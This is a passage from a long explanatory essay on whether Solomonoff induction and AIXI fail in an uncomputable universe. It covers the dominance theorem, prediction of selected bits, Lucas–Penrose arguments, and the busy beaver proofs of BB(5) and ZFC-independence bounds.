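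Dai noted that basing the prior on a machine with a halting box would leave the same problem, because the new prior would exclude still stronger devices. He ended by asking whether induction is impossible to formalise, whether the right formalism is still to be found, or whether our intuition about the story is mistaken.

### An agent that cannot doubt its prior

*Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai, 2010) makes a broader claim. People at first had no concept of probability. They later studied gambles, developed Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then realised that this prior is probably wrong or incomplete. Dai argued that an agent that maximises expected utility under the universal prior could not take the last step, or see that Bayesian updating is a mistake in some situations. He inferred that a mind can be highly intelligent and still incapable of philosophy, and he wondered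 why people are different. He suggested that nearly all minds might have this ability, with utility maximisers a rare exception, that evolution might have produced it as a side effect, or that people might have been lucky.

A small calculation supports a version of Dai's claim. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to the next bit being 0, and uses its own probabilities to compare predictors by expected log loss. The expected loss is 0.47 bits for the agent's own prediction, 1 bit for a predictor that gives 0 a probability of 0.5, and 0.68 bits for one that gives 0 a probability of 0.99. No other prediction can have a lower expected loss than the agent's own, so an agent that chose its prior by this test would always keep the one it had.

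The calculation works for any prior, including one that contains only biased coins, so the problem doesn't come from uncomputability. The calculation also leaves open what "realise" means. A program can find and print the short proof that the universal prior excludes halting boxes. But an agent that judges everything by expected utility under its prior has no reason to change the prior when it finds the proof. Dai and others noticed that the universal prior conflicted with what they would believe about the box, and took this as evidence against the prior. A designer could let a program revise its prior on similar grounds, but it would then no longer be the kind of agent Dai described.

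### From AIXI to its approximations

Nobody can build AIXI, so the objection matters in practice only if approximations have the same gap. Demski assumed that they do. He mentioned in parentheses that uncomputable theories need approximation, then went straight to his conclusion about any AI based on such a theory. This inference depends on two assumptions.

First, an approximation gives zero probability to the full sequence of a halting box's answers, as does every computable predictor. Suppose a computable predictor p gives some infinite sequence a probability of 0.3. The probability p gives to longer and longer beginnings of the sequence falls towards 0.3, so it eventually drops below 0.6. From then on, the correct next bit always has a conditional probability above 1/2. A program can therefore generate the rest of the sequence by always choosing the bit to which p gives the higher probability,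 so the sequence must be computable, unlike the box's answers.

Demski proposed a program built on formal logic, but the same proof applies to it if it turns its beliefs into computable predictions. His proposal can't remove this gap, though it may have other advantages.

The second assumption is that all of the program's reasoning consists of assigning such probabilities. AIXItl is a counterexample, because it searches for proofs about expected reward under the uncomputable universal prior, and so proves facts about the concept its own design is based on. Demski could answer that finding proofs mechanically is not comprehension, but he would then need an argument about comprehension that does not follow from the limits of computation. MC-AIXI-CTW fits his description better, since it cannot state a theorem.

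### Whether science needs uncomputable models

Demski's premise that physicists use uncomputable models has some appeal because physicists write equations about real numbers, almost all of which are uncomputable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in a 2008 blog post that science does not need uncomputable entities. Scientists make finitely many measurements, each of finite precision, so a finite string can record all of them, and some program prints that string. He held that a finite set could replace the real numbers in every practical application. Biologists already simulate the continuous equations of nerve cells on digital computers.

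Goertzel is right that finite data always have a computable account, so no experiment can force anyone to accept an uncomputable model. But that account may be only a list of the measurements. Scientists prefer a law to a list because the law is shorter and covers new cases, and "this is a halting box" has both advantages over a table of the box's past answers. So his argument does not show that an uncomputable model could never be the best explanation. Whether any physical phenomenon is best explained by one is a separate question.

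Calude (2009), in *Incomputability in Physics*, reported that no uncomputable real number had yet appeared in the natural sciences. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, discuss the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every physical system to any desired precision. They call it an empirical hypothesis whose truth is unknown, and they know of no empirical evidence against it. The use of real numbers is not evidence against it, since a program can often calculate the solutions of an equation to any number of digits.

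There are exceptions in the mathematics. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable later one. A simplified example conveys how this can happen. Suppose a wave starts at rest, travels at speed 1, and has the same initial height f(r) at every point at distance r from a centre. Its height at the centre at time t is then

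f(t) + t · f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. A function can be computable even though its slope is not. To construct one, number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for each program n that halts, after k steps, add this ripple to f:

2^(−n) · 2^(−k) · sin(2^k · (r − 1)).

At r = 1 the ripple has a height of 0 and a slope of 2^(−n). Programs that take a long time to halt add only very low ripples, so we can calculate f to any precision by running finitely many programs for a limited time. But the slope of f at r = 1 is the sum of 2^(−n) over all programs that halt. This sum is also the height of the wave at the centre at time 1, and its nth binary digit is 1 exactly when program n halts.

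Copeland and colleagues note that it is an open question whether the starting states this result needs can occur physically. The example above suggests why they might not. If r is in metres, a program that halts after 100 steps needs ripples about 5 × 10^(−30) metres long, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Reading the nth digit would also require measuring the height to within about 2^(−n).

General relativity offers something closer to the aliens' box. Copeland and colleagues describe a machine made of two ordinary computers, A and B, in a spacetime where B's endless lifetime fits into a finite time on A's clock. To determine whether a program p halts, A records "runs forever" while B runs p and sends a signal if it stops. If the signal arrives, A changes its answer. After an hour on A's clock, the answer is correct. This is the same guess-and-revise procedure that makes the halting problem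 limit computable, except that we know when no further revision can come.

Such spacetimes are consistent with Einstein's equations. István Németi and his colleagues have proposed using huge, slowly rotating black holes, while John Earman, John Norton, Scott Aaronson and others argue that the setup faces serious physical problems. The dispute is good evidence for part of the critics' case, because physicists and philosophers are debating whether nature permits a halting box, and a reasoner with the universal prior would give one side of that debate probability zero.

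### Undecidable questions about computable systems

Many results about uncomputability in physics instead concern systems that a program can simulate, but about which some questions can't be answered in general by any program. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off according to four simple rules, and a program can calculate the state of any finite pattern after any number of steps. But some patterns behave like universal Turing machines, so no program can determine for every pattern whether a given event will ever happen in it. The sequence of states that an observer sees is still computable, and M would learn to predict it.

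The spectral gap is a more physical case. A quantum material is "gapped" if there is a definite next energy level above its lowest possible energy, and "gapless" if the energies continue upward without a break. This strongly affects the material's properties. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can determine whether a material is gapped from a description of the forces between neighbouring particles. Their proof encodes the halting problem in an infinite family of two-dimensional lattices of atoms, so an algorithm that detected gaps would also solve the halting problem.

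The theorem also implies that such a lattice can appear gapless at every size a laboratory tries but become gapped at a larger size, and that no program can calculate in general where the change will occur. But the energies of each finite lattice come from a finite matrix, so a program can calculate them to any precision. M could therefore represent the measurements that samples of any particular size would produce. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly artificial, and they leave open whether the result extends to more natural ones.

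*Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) describes undecidable questions much closer to everyday science. Computers are physical systems, so whether a computer will ever stop is a question about physics, and no program can answer it in general. The most concise formulation of the laws of nature is also uncomputable, even if the laws themselves are computable. To be sure that a set of laws is the shortest possible, a physicist would have to rule out every shorter program that might produce the same data, including those that are still running.

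In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and co-authors argued for a much stronger conclusion. They used Gödel's theorem and related results to claim that no purely algorithmic theory can describe all of physics, and that the universe therefore cannot be a simulation. The Game of Life is a counterexample to this inference. Any laptop can run it, yet no consistent formal system whose proofs a program can check settles every question about what the game's patterns will eventually do. Showing that the universe is not algorithmic would require a physical process whose behaviour no program can reproduce, not just an unprovable statement about a process.

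## The view that no computable reasoner can out-predict Solomonoff induction

The universal prior rules out some worlds that people can describe, but a person who believes in one of those worlds may still be unable to predict it any better than Solomonoff induction does. This reply to critics came up on a logic mailing list, where Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, repeated his complaint that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe for no good reason.

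The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same day that the prior makes no such assumption. In his view, its purpose is to beat "any computable probability distribution you could put over the universe". If a person's reasoning is a computation, it is among the programs in Solomonoff's mixture, even when the person is reasoning about something uncomputable. The next day, Dai conceded that a computable human couldn't beat Solomonoff induction in a prediction game, and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics didn't seem to help.

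In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg distinguishes reliability, the guarantee of eventually finding the true probabilities, from optimality. A predictor is optimal if it does about as well as every rival predictor in some class, whatever the data. The convergence theorem is about reliability and requires a computable world, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about optimality and requires only that the rivals be computable. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which is that we can't show in advance that induction will succeed, but we may be able to show that it succeeds whenever any method does.

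### The dominance theorem

Let v be a computable predictor, meaning a program that takes the data so far and outputs a probability for each possible next symbol. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the symbols that actually occurred yields v(x), its probability for the whole string x. If those probabilities were 1/2, 3/4 and 2/3, then v(x) is 1/4 and v's total log loss is 2 bits. The theorem is that

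M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(v)) · v(x), for every string x,

where K(v) is the length of the shortest program for v. The constant c is above zero and depends on the universal machine, but not on v or x.

The proof starts by turning v into a machine V that prints random data with v's probabilities. V reads coin flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. If v assigns probability 3/4 to the first symbol being 0, V prints 0 when the number is below 3/4 and 1 when it is above. V then divides the interval containing the number according to v's probabilities for the second symbol, and so on. The probability that V's output begins with x is therefore v(x).

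The universal machine can imitate V after reading a finite string d that describes V. It then treats the rest of its input as V's input. The shortest such d is at most b bits longer than K(v), where b bits are enough for the code that turns a predictor into a machine like V.

If the universal machine's input is a sequence of coin flips, the sequence begins with d with probability 2^(−ℓ(d)), where ℓ(d) is the length of d. When it does, the output begins with x with probability v(x). Other inputs that produce x can only add to M(x), so M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(d)) · v(x). Since ℓ(d) is at most K(v) + b, the theorem holds with c = 2^(−b). As *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains, every program that prints anything on such a machine splits into a description of a machine and an input for it. This is why the sum over programs is also a weighted average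 over data sources.

The proof never uses any fact about where x came from. Taking logarithms gives

M's log loss on x ≤ v's log loss on x + ℓ(d).

If d is 100 bits long, v can never be more than 100 bits ahead of M. Over a million symbols, that is an average of at most 0.0001 bits per symbol. The 100-bit limit holds even if an adversary with a halting oracle chooses every symbol.

The guarantee is weaker for more complex predictors. A one-gigabyte predictor takes about 8 billion bits to describe. If it outperformed M by one bit every second, it could do so for about 250 years before reaching the theorem's limit. M can do that badly only if no much shorter program predicts the data nearly as well, but the theorem doesn't rule this out.

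Dominance can limit how far M falls behind even where the convergence theorem doesn't apply, as with a bent coin. *two questions about solomonoff induction* considers independent flips whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number r, which puts the source outside M's hypothesis class. But Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips, is computable. Its loss over n flips exceeds that of any fixed probability, including r, by at most log₂(n + 1) bits. Over a million flips, someone who knew r exactly would therefore beat M by at most 20 bits plus the length of a short program for Laplace's rule. M's average disadvantage per flip shrinks to zero as the number of flips grows. It is harder to show that M's probability for heads also converges to r, and the post and its comments offer no proof, only an expectation that it does.

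### Why the score matters

The theorem is about log loss, and a different scoring rule can rank predictors differently. Dai imagined a being with enough computing power to simulate Solomonoff induction, who always makes the next symbol the opposite of the one M rates more likely. If we count correct guesses, M gets every one wrong. The rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often, because M can't keep rating 0 more likely when every symbol is 1, so this trivial program's lead over M grows without limit.

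Yudkowsky replied that M's probabilities should approach 1/2 on such a sequence, so its total loss would exceed that of a predictor that treated the data as fair coin flips by only a finite amount. The dominance theorem proves him right. M gives each actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per symbol. The fair-coin predictor loses exactly one bit per symbol, and M's total loss can exceed the fair-coin predictor's total by only a constant. M's excesses over one bit therefore have a finite sum, so they shrink to zero and its probabilities approach 1/2.

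He also asked whether a good log loss would carry over to good decisions when the environment is not hostile in this way. For data from a computable source it does. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, bounds the expected total of any loss that lies between 0 and 1 per step:

(√L_M − √L_μ)² ≤ 2 · ln(1/w).

Here L_M is the expected loss from acting on M's predictions, L_μ is the expected loss from acting on the true probabilities, and w is the weight of the true source in the mixture. Suppose w is 2^(−100) and guessing from the true probabilities would give 10,000 expected wrong guesses. Guessing from M's predictions would then give at most about 12,500. The bound holds only for a computable source, so it doesn't apply to Dai's adversary. Dominance alone bounds M's log loss on every sequence, but not the loss from acting on M's predictions.

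### Programs as methods of prediction

Yudkowsky's reply suggests thinking of M's hypotheses instead as methods of prediction. Christopher King developed this idea in a June 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable*. He argued that the case for Solomonoff induction rests on the original Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically. It doesn't rest on the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system. M's programs then include every systematic method of prediction that any person has used or will use.

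Reading the hypotheses as methods rather than possible worlds leaves the mathematics unchanged but changes what a prior probability of zero means. If the hypotheses are possible worlds, giving zero to a halting box amounts to declaring that the box can't exist, which seems dogmatic. Under the methods reading, the zero means only that no program prints all of the box's answers, which is a theorem.

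King illustrates the idea with a dialogue between Alice, who uses Solomonoff induction, and Bob, a human. Bob has found an orb in space that he believes is emitting the digits of Omega. He has calculated the first two digits himself, and they match. Alice is only mildly surprised, since two decimal digits match by chance one time in a hundred, or about six and a half bits. Bob says he can now predict what the orb will emit next. But he has no way to calculate the later digits, and if he is right about the orb, they will look random to him. Alice can treat them as random too, so she predicts them as well as he does.

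Bob then uses the orb's digits to forecast which theorems mathematicians will prove, and his forecasts come true. This works because a program that searches for a proof of a given statement stops exactly when a proof exists, and enough digits of Omega determine whether it stops. Alice makes the same connection, because getting from digits already seen to a forecast about a theorem is an ordinary computation. Some of her programs perform it, and M puts no limit on their running time. Neither her programs nor Bob can predict the digits in advance.

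A commenter on King's post objected that Alice couldn't learn this. She would agree that the digits had been uncannily useful so far, but would attribute that to coincidence and not expect the next ones to help. King answered that a program can treat the digits as random when predicting the orb and as informative when predicting everything else.

King is right, as a simpler case shows. Suppose two devices take turns emitting random-looking bits, and the second always emits the same bit as the first. One hypothesis is that all the bits are independent coin flips and the matches are coincidences, and another is that the first device flips coins and the second copies it. Both are computable sources, although neither specifies the bits. If the copying hypothesis takes 40 more bits to describe, it starts with odds of about one to a trillion against the coincidence hypothesis. Each matching pair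 doubles those odds, so the two hypotheses are equally likely after 40 pairs, and copying is favored by about a million to one after 60.

The commenter's worry would apply to a reasoner whose hypotheses had to calculate every bit of the data, but M's hypotheses can leave some bits to chance and still make other bits depend on them. The commenter then fell back on a better point, that a single halting box rarely yields predictions about anything we could observe, and suggested that examples with two uncomputable things were easier to find. King agreed and offered two orbs that both emit Omega as an example.

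### Patterns inside unpredictable data

Dominance limits M's total loss on the two devices. Suppose the copying predictor has a 50-bit description. Over 1,000 pairs it loses 1,000 bits, all of them on the first device. M therefore loses at most 1,050 bits, while a predictor that treats every bit as an independent coin flip loses 2,000. But the theorem limits only the sum, so it doesn't rule out that M does slightly better than chance on the first device and keeps making occasional mistakes about the second.

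Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, settled what happens to the copied bits. They remark that any child would quickly learn such a pattern, yet experts had failed for six years to answer the question, which Hutter posed in 2004. The theorem concerns the rescaled version of M, whose next-symbol probabilities add up to 1.

Let f be a computable rule that, given the data so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. Suppose that on some infinite sequence f makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are correct. Then the probability that rescaled M assigns to the correct bit converges to 1 at the points where f predicts. The other bits can be anything, including the output of a halting box.

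The proof compares programs that continue the history h with the right bit, say 1, and programs that continue it with the wrong bit, 0. A program that prints h0 first departs from f's predictions at that 0. Because f is computable, a machine can detect the departure and stop the program there, which gives a program that prints exactly h0 and stops. A little extra code flips the last bit, giving a program that prints exactly h1 and stops. The total weight of the programs that print h0 is therefore at most a constant times the total weight of the programs that print exactly h1 and stop.

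But a program that stops, unlike one that keeps going, has to contain information about where to stop. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller and colleagues proved that for any infinite sequence, as n grows, the programs that print exactly the first n bits and stop make up a vanishing fraction of the total weight of programs whose output begins with those bits. So the wrong bit's share of the probability falls to zero.

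This matters for ordinary learning too. In a stream of images and labels, the labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable process generates the images. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues implies that rescaled M would learn the labels if the data are binary, and they expect the proof to extend to any finite alphabet. A second version of the theorem covers a case closer to King's orb. Suppose someone lists programs that all halt, each followed by the first bit of its output. Perhaps no computable process can produce the list, but a predictor can find each bit by running the program before it, and rescaled M learns to do so.

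Plain M can fail to predict even copied bits. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every bit appears twice, yet M's probability for the second copy doesn't converge to 1. This is because M keeps assigning probability to the sequence ending, rather than to the wrong bit.

The construction of such a sequence starts with a number n and an empty string z. It computes rising estimates of M(z0) and M(z1), and whenever one of them exceeds 2^(−n), it extends z with the other bit. Each extension uses up more than 2^(−n) of the available probability, so the process must eventually stop. At that point the two continuations of z have a total probability of at most 2^(1−n). But z is fairly probable, because a program can generate it from n alone. For n = 30, the continuations have a total probability of at most about two in a billion, while M(z) is at least on the order of 1/900, up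 to a constant factor. M therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to nothing following z. Joining such strings for larger and larger n, and then doubling every bit, gives the sequence.

Defenders can avoid this problem by using rescaled M. Rescaling never lowers the probability of the observed data, so the dominance theorem still holds, and the rescaled predictions are still limit computable. Lattimore and colleagues leave the rate of convergence on selected bits open, and they suspect that their theorem fails if f may run forever instead of announcing that it abstains. The theorem covers only bits that a rule predicts with certainty, so it doesn't establish that M's probabilities for fair coin flips converge to 1/2 when the flips alternate with bits chosen by an uncomputable adversary.

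### What dominance leaves open

Dominance doesn't single out M as the best prior. Demski pointed out in the 2009 thread that other uncomputable priors dominate M. One example is the average of M and the hypothesis that the data are a halting box's answers. Its loss exceeds M's by at most one bit on any data, and on the box's answers its total loss is at most one bit, while M's grows without limit. No program can calculate this average exactly, but the same is true of M. Limit computability isn't a reason to prefer M either, since a program can also approach this average by revising its guesses about which programs halt.

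Considering only computable rivals makes sense if those are the only predictors anyone can use. But M is uncomputable, so by that standard it isn't usable either, as *Solomonoff induction* emphasises. Dai also asked what would happen if a person used uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts. King would treat the source of those thoughts as part of the environment, from which M could learn. This works if M receives the same signals as the person. If the person consults a halting box in private, their predictions are no longer a computable function of the data M receives, so the theorem doesn't apply.

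A program that approximates M loses most of the guarantee. Demski accepted that any better prior he might propose would have to run on a computer, and so could not strictly dominate M. He was right, but this doesn't mean that a program approximating M would beat one built on his ideas. Both would be computable, so by Putnam's argument each would predict some data badly. The approximation is only guaranteed to dominate the predictors it actually runs. For example, an equal-weight average of a million predictors never loses more than 20 bits to the best of them, on any data. Outside that guarantee, even a well-motivated approximation can go wrong. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant 2015) gives a case where a method inspired by Solomonoff induction fails to converge to the correct probabilities for the output of a simple Turing machine. The machine uses bits that take exponential time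 to compute, and no faster algorithm predicts those bits consistently better than a biased coin.

Dominance also concerns only predictions. Demski still wanted a prior that could explicitly recognise a halting box, given enough evidence, and matching everyone's forecasts doesn't give M that ability. Alice can exploit the orb without any hypothesis that its digits are Omega's. Dai accepted the bound for computable probabilities but then devised betting games in which he thought a person who reasons about uncomputable quantities would still do better.

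## The view that human reasoning has the same limits

The dominance theorem covers only computable rivals, so Yudkowsky's reply to Dai applies to people only if human reasoning is a computation. Many defenders of AIXI believe that it is, and they point out that nobody computes an uncomputable object. A mathematician who reasons about Omega works with a finite definition and writes finite proofs, and a program can do the same. Demski's distinction between reasoning about such objects and computing them therefore doesn't separate people from machines.

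If the defenders are right, Putnam's diagonal argument applies to people too. For any person, there would be a computable sequence they would never learn to predict, however long they lived.

### Turing's analysis of calculation

Alan Turing's 1936 paper introducing his machines contains the best argument that at least some human thinking is computable. As Rapaport (2022) explains in *Will AI Succeed?*, Turing studied how people calculate and then showed that a machine could calculate in the same way.

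Turing imagined a clerk calculating with a pencil on paper ruled into squares. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because among infinitely many some would look almost identical. The clerk can also take in only a few squares at a glance. Turing's example was the pair 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999, which nobody can tell apart without counting the digits. For a similar reason, he assumed that only finitely many of the clerk's states of mind matter to the calculation. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine what the clerk does next. A finite table can therefore list everything the clerk might do, and that table is a Turing machine.

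He also gave a version that doesn't mention states of mind. The clerk can stop at any moment and leave a note with instructions for someone else to carry on. Since the clerk could do this after every step, a series of notes could replace the states of mind.

The argument covers people who follow rules without insight, as in long division, but not how someone comes up with a proof. A brain may also contain processes that are nothing like following a rule. Whether a program can simulate a brain is a question about physics, which can't be settled by Turing's analysis of a clerk. Kurt Gödel objected in a note from about 1972 that the mind constantly develops, so the number of its distinct states might grow without limit. But growth alone wouldn't take a mind beyond Turing machines, because a program with an unlimited tape can also pass through infinitely many configurations. The mind would have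 to grow in a way that no program could reproduce.

Random events in the brain wouldn't be enough either. A program with access to coin flips can print an uncomputable sequence, but Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that it has zero probability of printing any particular one, such as a halting box's answers.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and one of his versions uses the halting problem.

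Let A be a program for detecting programs that run forever. Given the text of a program p, A stops only if it determines that p never stops when given its own text. Assume that what A determines is always right. Now give A its own text. If A stopped, it would have determined that A never stops on this input, which would be false. So A runs forever on its own text. We have just shown this, but A can never determine it, even though it is the kind of fact A is designed to detect.

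If someone claims that A contains every method mathematicians have for showing that programs run forever, the mathematicians can apparently refute this by pointing to a program that they know runs forever but that A can't show does. Adding that fact to A gives a new program, which misses another fact of the same kind. The argument only requires people to answer one halting question that the proposed program can't, not every halting question. Lucas also considered whether people might be machines that contradict themselves. He replied that people try to remove contradictions they notice in their beliefs, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding depends on a physical process that no program can simulate, and he suggested looking for it in a future theory of quantum gravity.

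The argument's weak point is its assumption that A is always right. Without it, the argument shows only that if A is free of error, A runs forever on its own text. A program can prove this conditional too. To conclude that A does run forever on its own text, the mathematicians would need to know that A is free of error. If A contains all their methods, they would therefore need to know that their own reasoning is free of error. Putnam made this objection in 1960. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that the argument leaves open the possibility that we are machines that can't discover our own program.

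Mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of their own systems. Gottlob Frege believed he had found secure foundations for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. W. V. Quine published a system in 1940 that was also inconsistent. Most mathematicians trust the ZF axioms, partly because about a century of use has produced no contradiction. This trust is reasonable, but that record is evidence from experience, which a program could weigh too.

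Penrose's 1994 book gives a second argument, in which a mathematician learns that she is a certain program F. Because she trusts her own reasoning, she would also trust F′, the combination of F and the information that she is F. She could then conclude that F′ is consistent. But F′ now describes all her reasoning, and if it is consistent, it can't prove that it is. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from assuming that she knows her own reasoning to be sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, through an argument like Gödel's, whether or not she is a program.

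Rapaport observes that no argument against the computability of thought is generally accepted, unlike the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable. Minds could therefore be computable, but the lack of an accepted argument against this is not positive evidence for it.

### Bringsjord's case

The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord holds that people hypercompute, or process information in ways that no Turing machine can. In a podcast interview, Multiverses' *Hypercomputation*, he recalled an exchange with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. There are uncountably many functions from natural numbers to natural numbers, and Turing machines can compute only a tiny fraction of them. Bringsjord found it very odd that minds limited to computable functions could prove so many theorems about the uncomputable ones.

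A theorem about uncountably many functions is still a finite text. People can write only countably many texts, so they can single out only countably many of the functions. They know about the rest only through general statements, which a program can derive from the same axioms. The argument also proves too much, because a mind with a device that solves the halting problem could still compute only countably many functions, and its theorems about the others should seem just as odd.

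Bringsjord's other main example is deciding whether two programs compute the same function. This is a Π2 problem, harder than the halting problem, and he argued that good software developers deal with it all the time. They do settle many cases. For example, they can prove by induction that a loop adding the numbers from 1 to n always gives the same result as the formula n(n + 1)/2. Other cases remain open. One program might print 0 for every n, while another checks every even number from 4 to n and prints 1 if any is not the sum of two primes, or 0 otherwise. These programs are equivalent only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

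Bringsjord anticipated the reply that developers are just lucky, but they don't need luck, because they mostly write programs whose workings they can explain. He also said that we can no longer expect someone with a PhD in computer science to prove even a fairly simple program correct, which he blamed on teaching. Better teaching would let people handle more cases, but he gave no reason to think that they could ever handle all of them.

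He also complained that AI researchers keep postponing the date when machines will match human minds. He said this when OpenAI's o1-preview was new, and in any case slow progress would not show that a problem is uncomputable.

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues published a more direct argument, based on the busy beaver problem. They argued, roughly, that people have found the first few values, and that if people can find the value for n states, they can eventually find it for n + 1. It would follow that people can find all the values, which no Turing machine can do. The argument depends on the step from n to n + 1, which people have since taken once, from four states to five.

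### How people found BB(5)

Researchers have twice been too pessimistic about which busy beaver values people could prove. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four-state machines seemed "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof of BB(4) = 107 in 1983. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5). By then Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this was the maximum, someone had to prove that every other five-state machine either stops no later or never stops, and that took until 2024.

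There are about 16.7 trillion possible rule tables with five states. Blanchard and colleagues reduced these to 181,385,789. They started with an empty table, and whenever a machine reached a missing rule, they created a separate machine for each way of writing that rule. This avoids listing machines that differ only in rules they never reach. They also kept only one machine from each group that differs only in the names of the states.

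They then ran programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether the machines in a large family ever stop. Nearly all the deciders look for a trap, meaning a set of situations that includes the starting one, never includes stopping, and that no step can leave. For instance, suppose whenever a machine in state A reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A. The trap consists of all situations in which the machine is in state A and the cell under its head and every cell to the right contain 0. Each step leads to another situation of the same kind, so the machine never stops.

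No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into an infinite loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines of code for the proof checker Coq.

Brady examined his last unsettled four-state machines on long printouts and was satisfied that none would stop. The BB(5) proof requires much less trust. Coq verifies that the deciders are correct, runs them on all the machines, and checks the thirteen individual proofs, all in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq has to check only a 121-line file that contains the theorem's statement and definitions. The announcement, bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, reported that independent Coq experts had confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

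The contributors needed great ingenuity, but nothing they did requires abilities beyond a Turing machine's. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that ZF can formalise every technique in the proof. A program that listed every proof from the ZF axioms would therefore eventually prove the value of BB(5), although it might take absurdly long. Because there is no universal decider, people had to keep inventing methods for the remaining machines. Their success at five states doesn't guarantee that they will always find another method.

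### BB(6) and the limit of set theory

The same approach has not yet settled six states. There are about 33 billion machines to consider, and the bbchallenge wiki lists 608 as unsettled on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. One of them, Antihydra, poses the Collatz-like problem mentioned earlier. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and keeps replacing x with 3x/2 if x is even, or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd:

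8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, …

It stops only if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. We can keep a score that rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd number, so that Antihydra stops when the score drops below zero. If odd and even numbers came up like coin flips, the probability r that the score ever fell to one below its present value would satisfy

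r = 1/2 + r³/2.

If the next number is odd, the score falls at once. If it is even, the score then has to fall by three. The relevant solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The score has already passed a billion, so Blanchard and colleagues estimate that Antihydra has a probability of about 5 × 10^(−224,394,395) of stopping.

Nobody has proved that Antihydra runs forever. People's confidence that it does comes from a statistical model that a program could use too. Such models can be badly wrong. Some have given a probability of 1 that a machine would stop when people later proved that it never does. For another six-state machine, the estimated chance of running forever is 3/5, which doesn't suggest that people have special insight into it.

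AI systems now do part of this work, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) credits them with a large share of the six-state machines settled that September. They get stuck in places similar to where people do. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a system based on Google's Gemini found and proved rules that describe how 11 six-state machines behave, but it is still unknown whether those machines stop.

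For larger machines, there is a limit that ingenuity within set theory can't overcome. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) asked for the smallest n at which BB(n) is independent of ZFC, meaning that ZFC can't prove its value. (ZFC is ZF plus the axiom of choice, which doesn't change which machines it can prove run forever.) Their machine had 7,910 states. Others brought the number down to 748 the same month and to 432 by August 2025. Four more records followed in October 2026, most with help from ChatGPT or Claude. The smallest machine BusyBeaverWiki lists has 215 states and is Vladimir Reshetnikov's, from 21 October 2026.

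Reshetnikov's machine, like the 748-state one, stops only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, so ZFC can't prove the value of BB(215) if ZFC is consistent. The true threshold may be much lower, and Aaronson tentatively conjectured in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that it is 7, 8 or 9 states.

Anyone who knew the value of BB(215) could in principle use it to establish that ZF is consistent. So if people can always get from BB(n) to BB(n + 1), then by n = 215 at the latest they must establish ZF's consistency, using something stronger than ZF. Bringsjord's 2006 argument therefore runs into the same difficulty as Lucas's.

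Mathematicians and programs can both adopt the same stronger axiom, but there will still be a Turing machine whose halting the stronger theory can neither prove nor disprove. For ZFC plus an axiom about very large infinite sets called subtle cardinals, one such machine has 493 states.

Dai and Demski came close to this point in their 2009 exchange. Dai suggested defining a language of all the truths that computable minds can prove, since computable people could never prove anything beyond it. Demski answered that it would contain every truth that has a finite statement, because some program takes each such truth as an axiom and prints it. A computable reasoner can therefore always improve by adding true axioms. He said the difficulty is knowing which axioms are true. No one has shown that people have a general method for knowing this either.

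### Parity, and a person with a halting box

No one has identified an uncomputable problem that people can solve in general, so the evidence supports parity between people and programs. Critics therefore can't fault AIXI's approximations merely for failing to solve the halting problem. But parity doesn't prove that the approximations lack nothing. People and programs could share a limitation, and the brain could still contain an uncomputable process that has had no detectable effect on the busy beaver results so far. The parity is also between people and the best programs, such as those that search for proofs, so it doesn't extend to MC-AIXI-CTW, which has no way to state Goldbach's conjecture.

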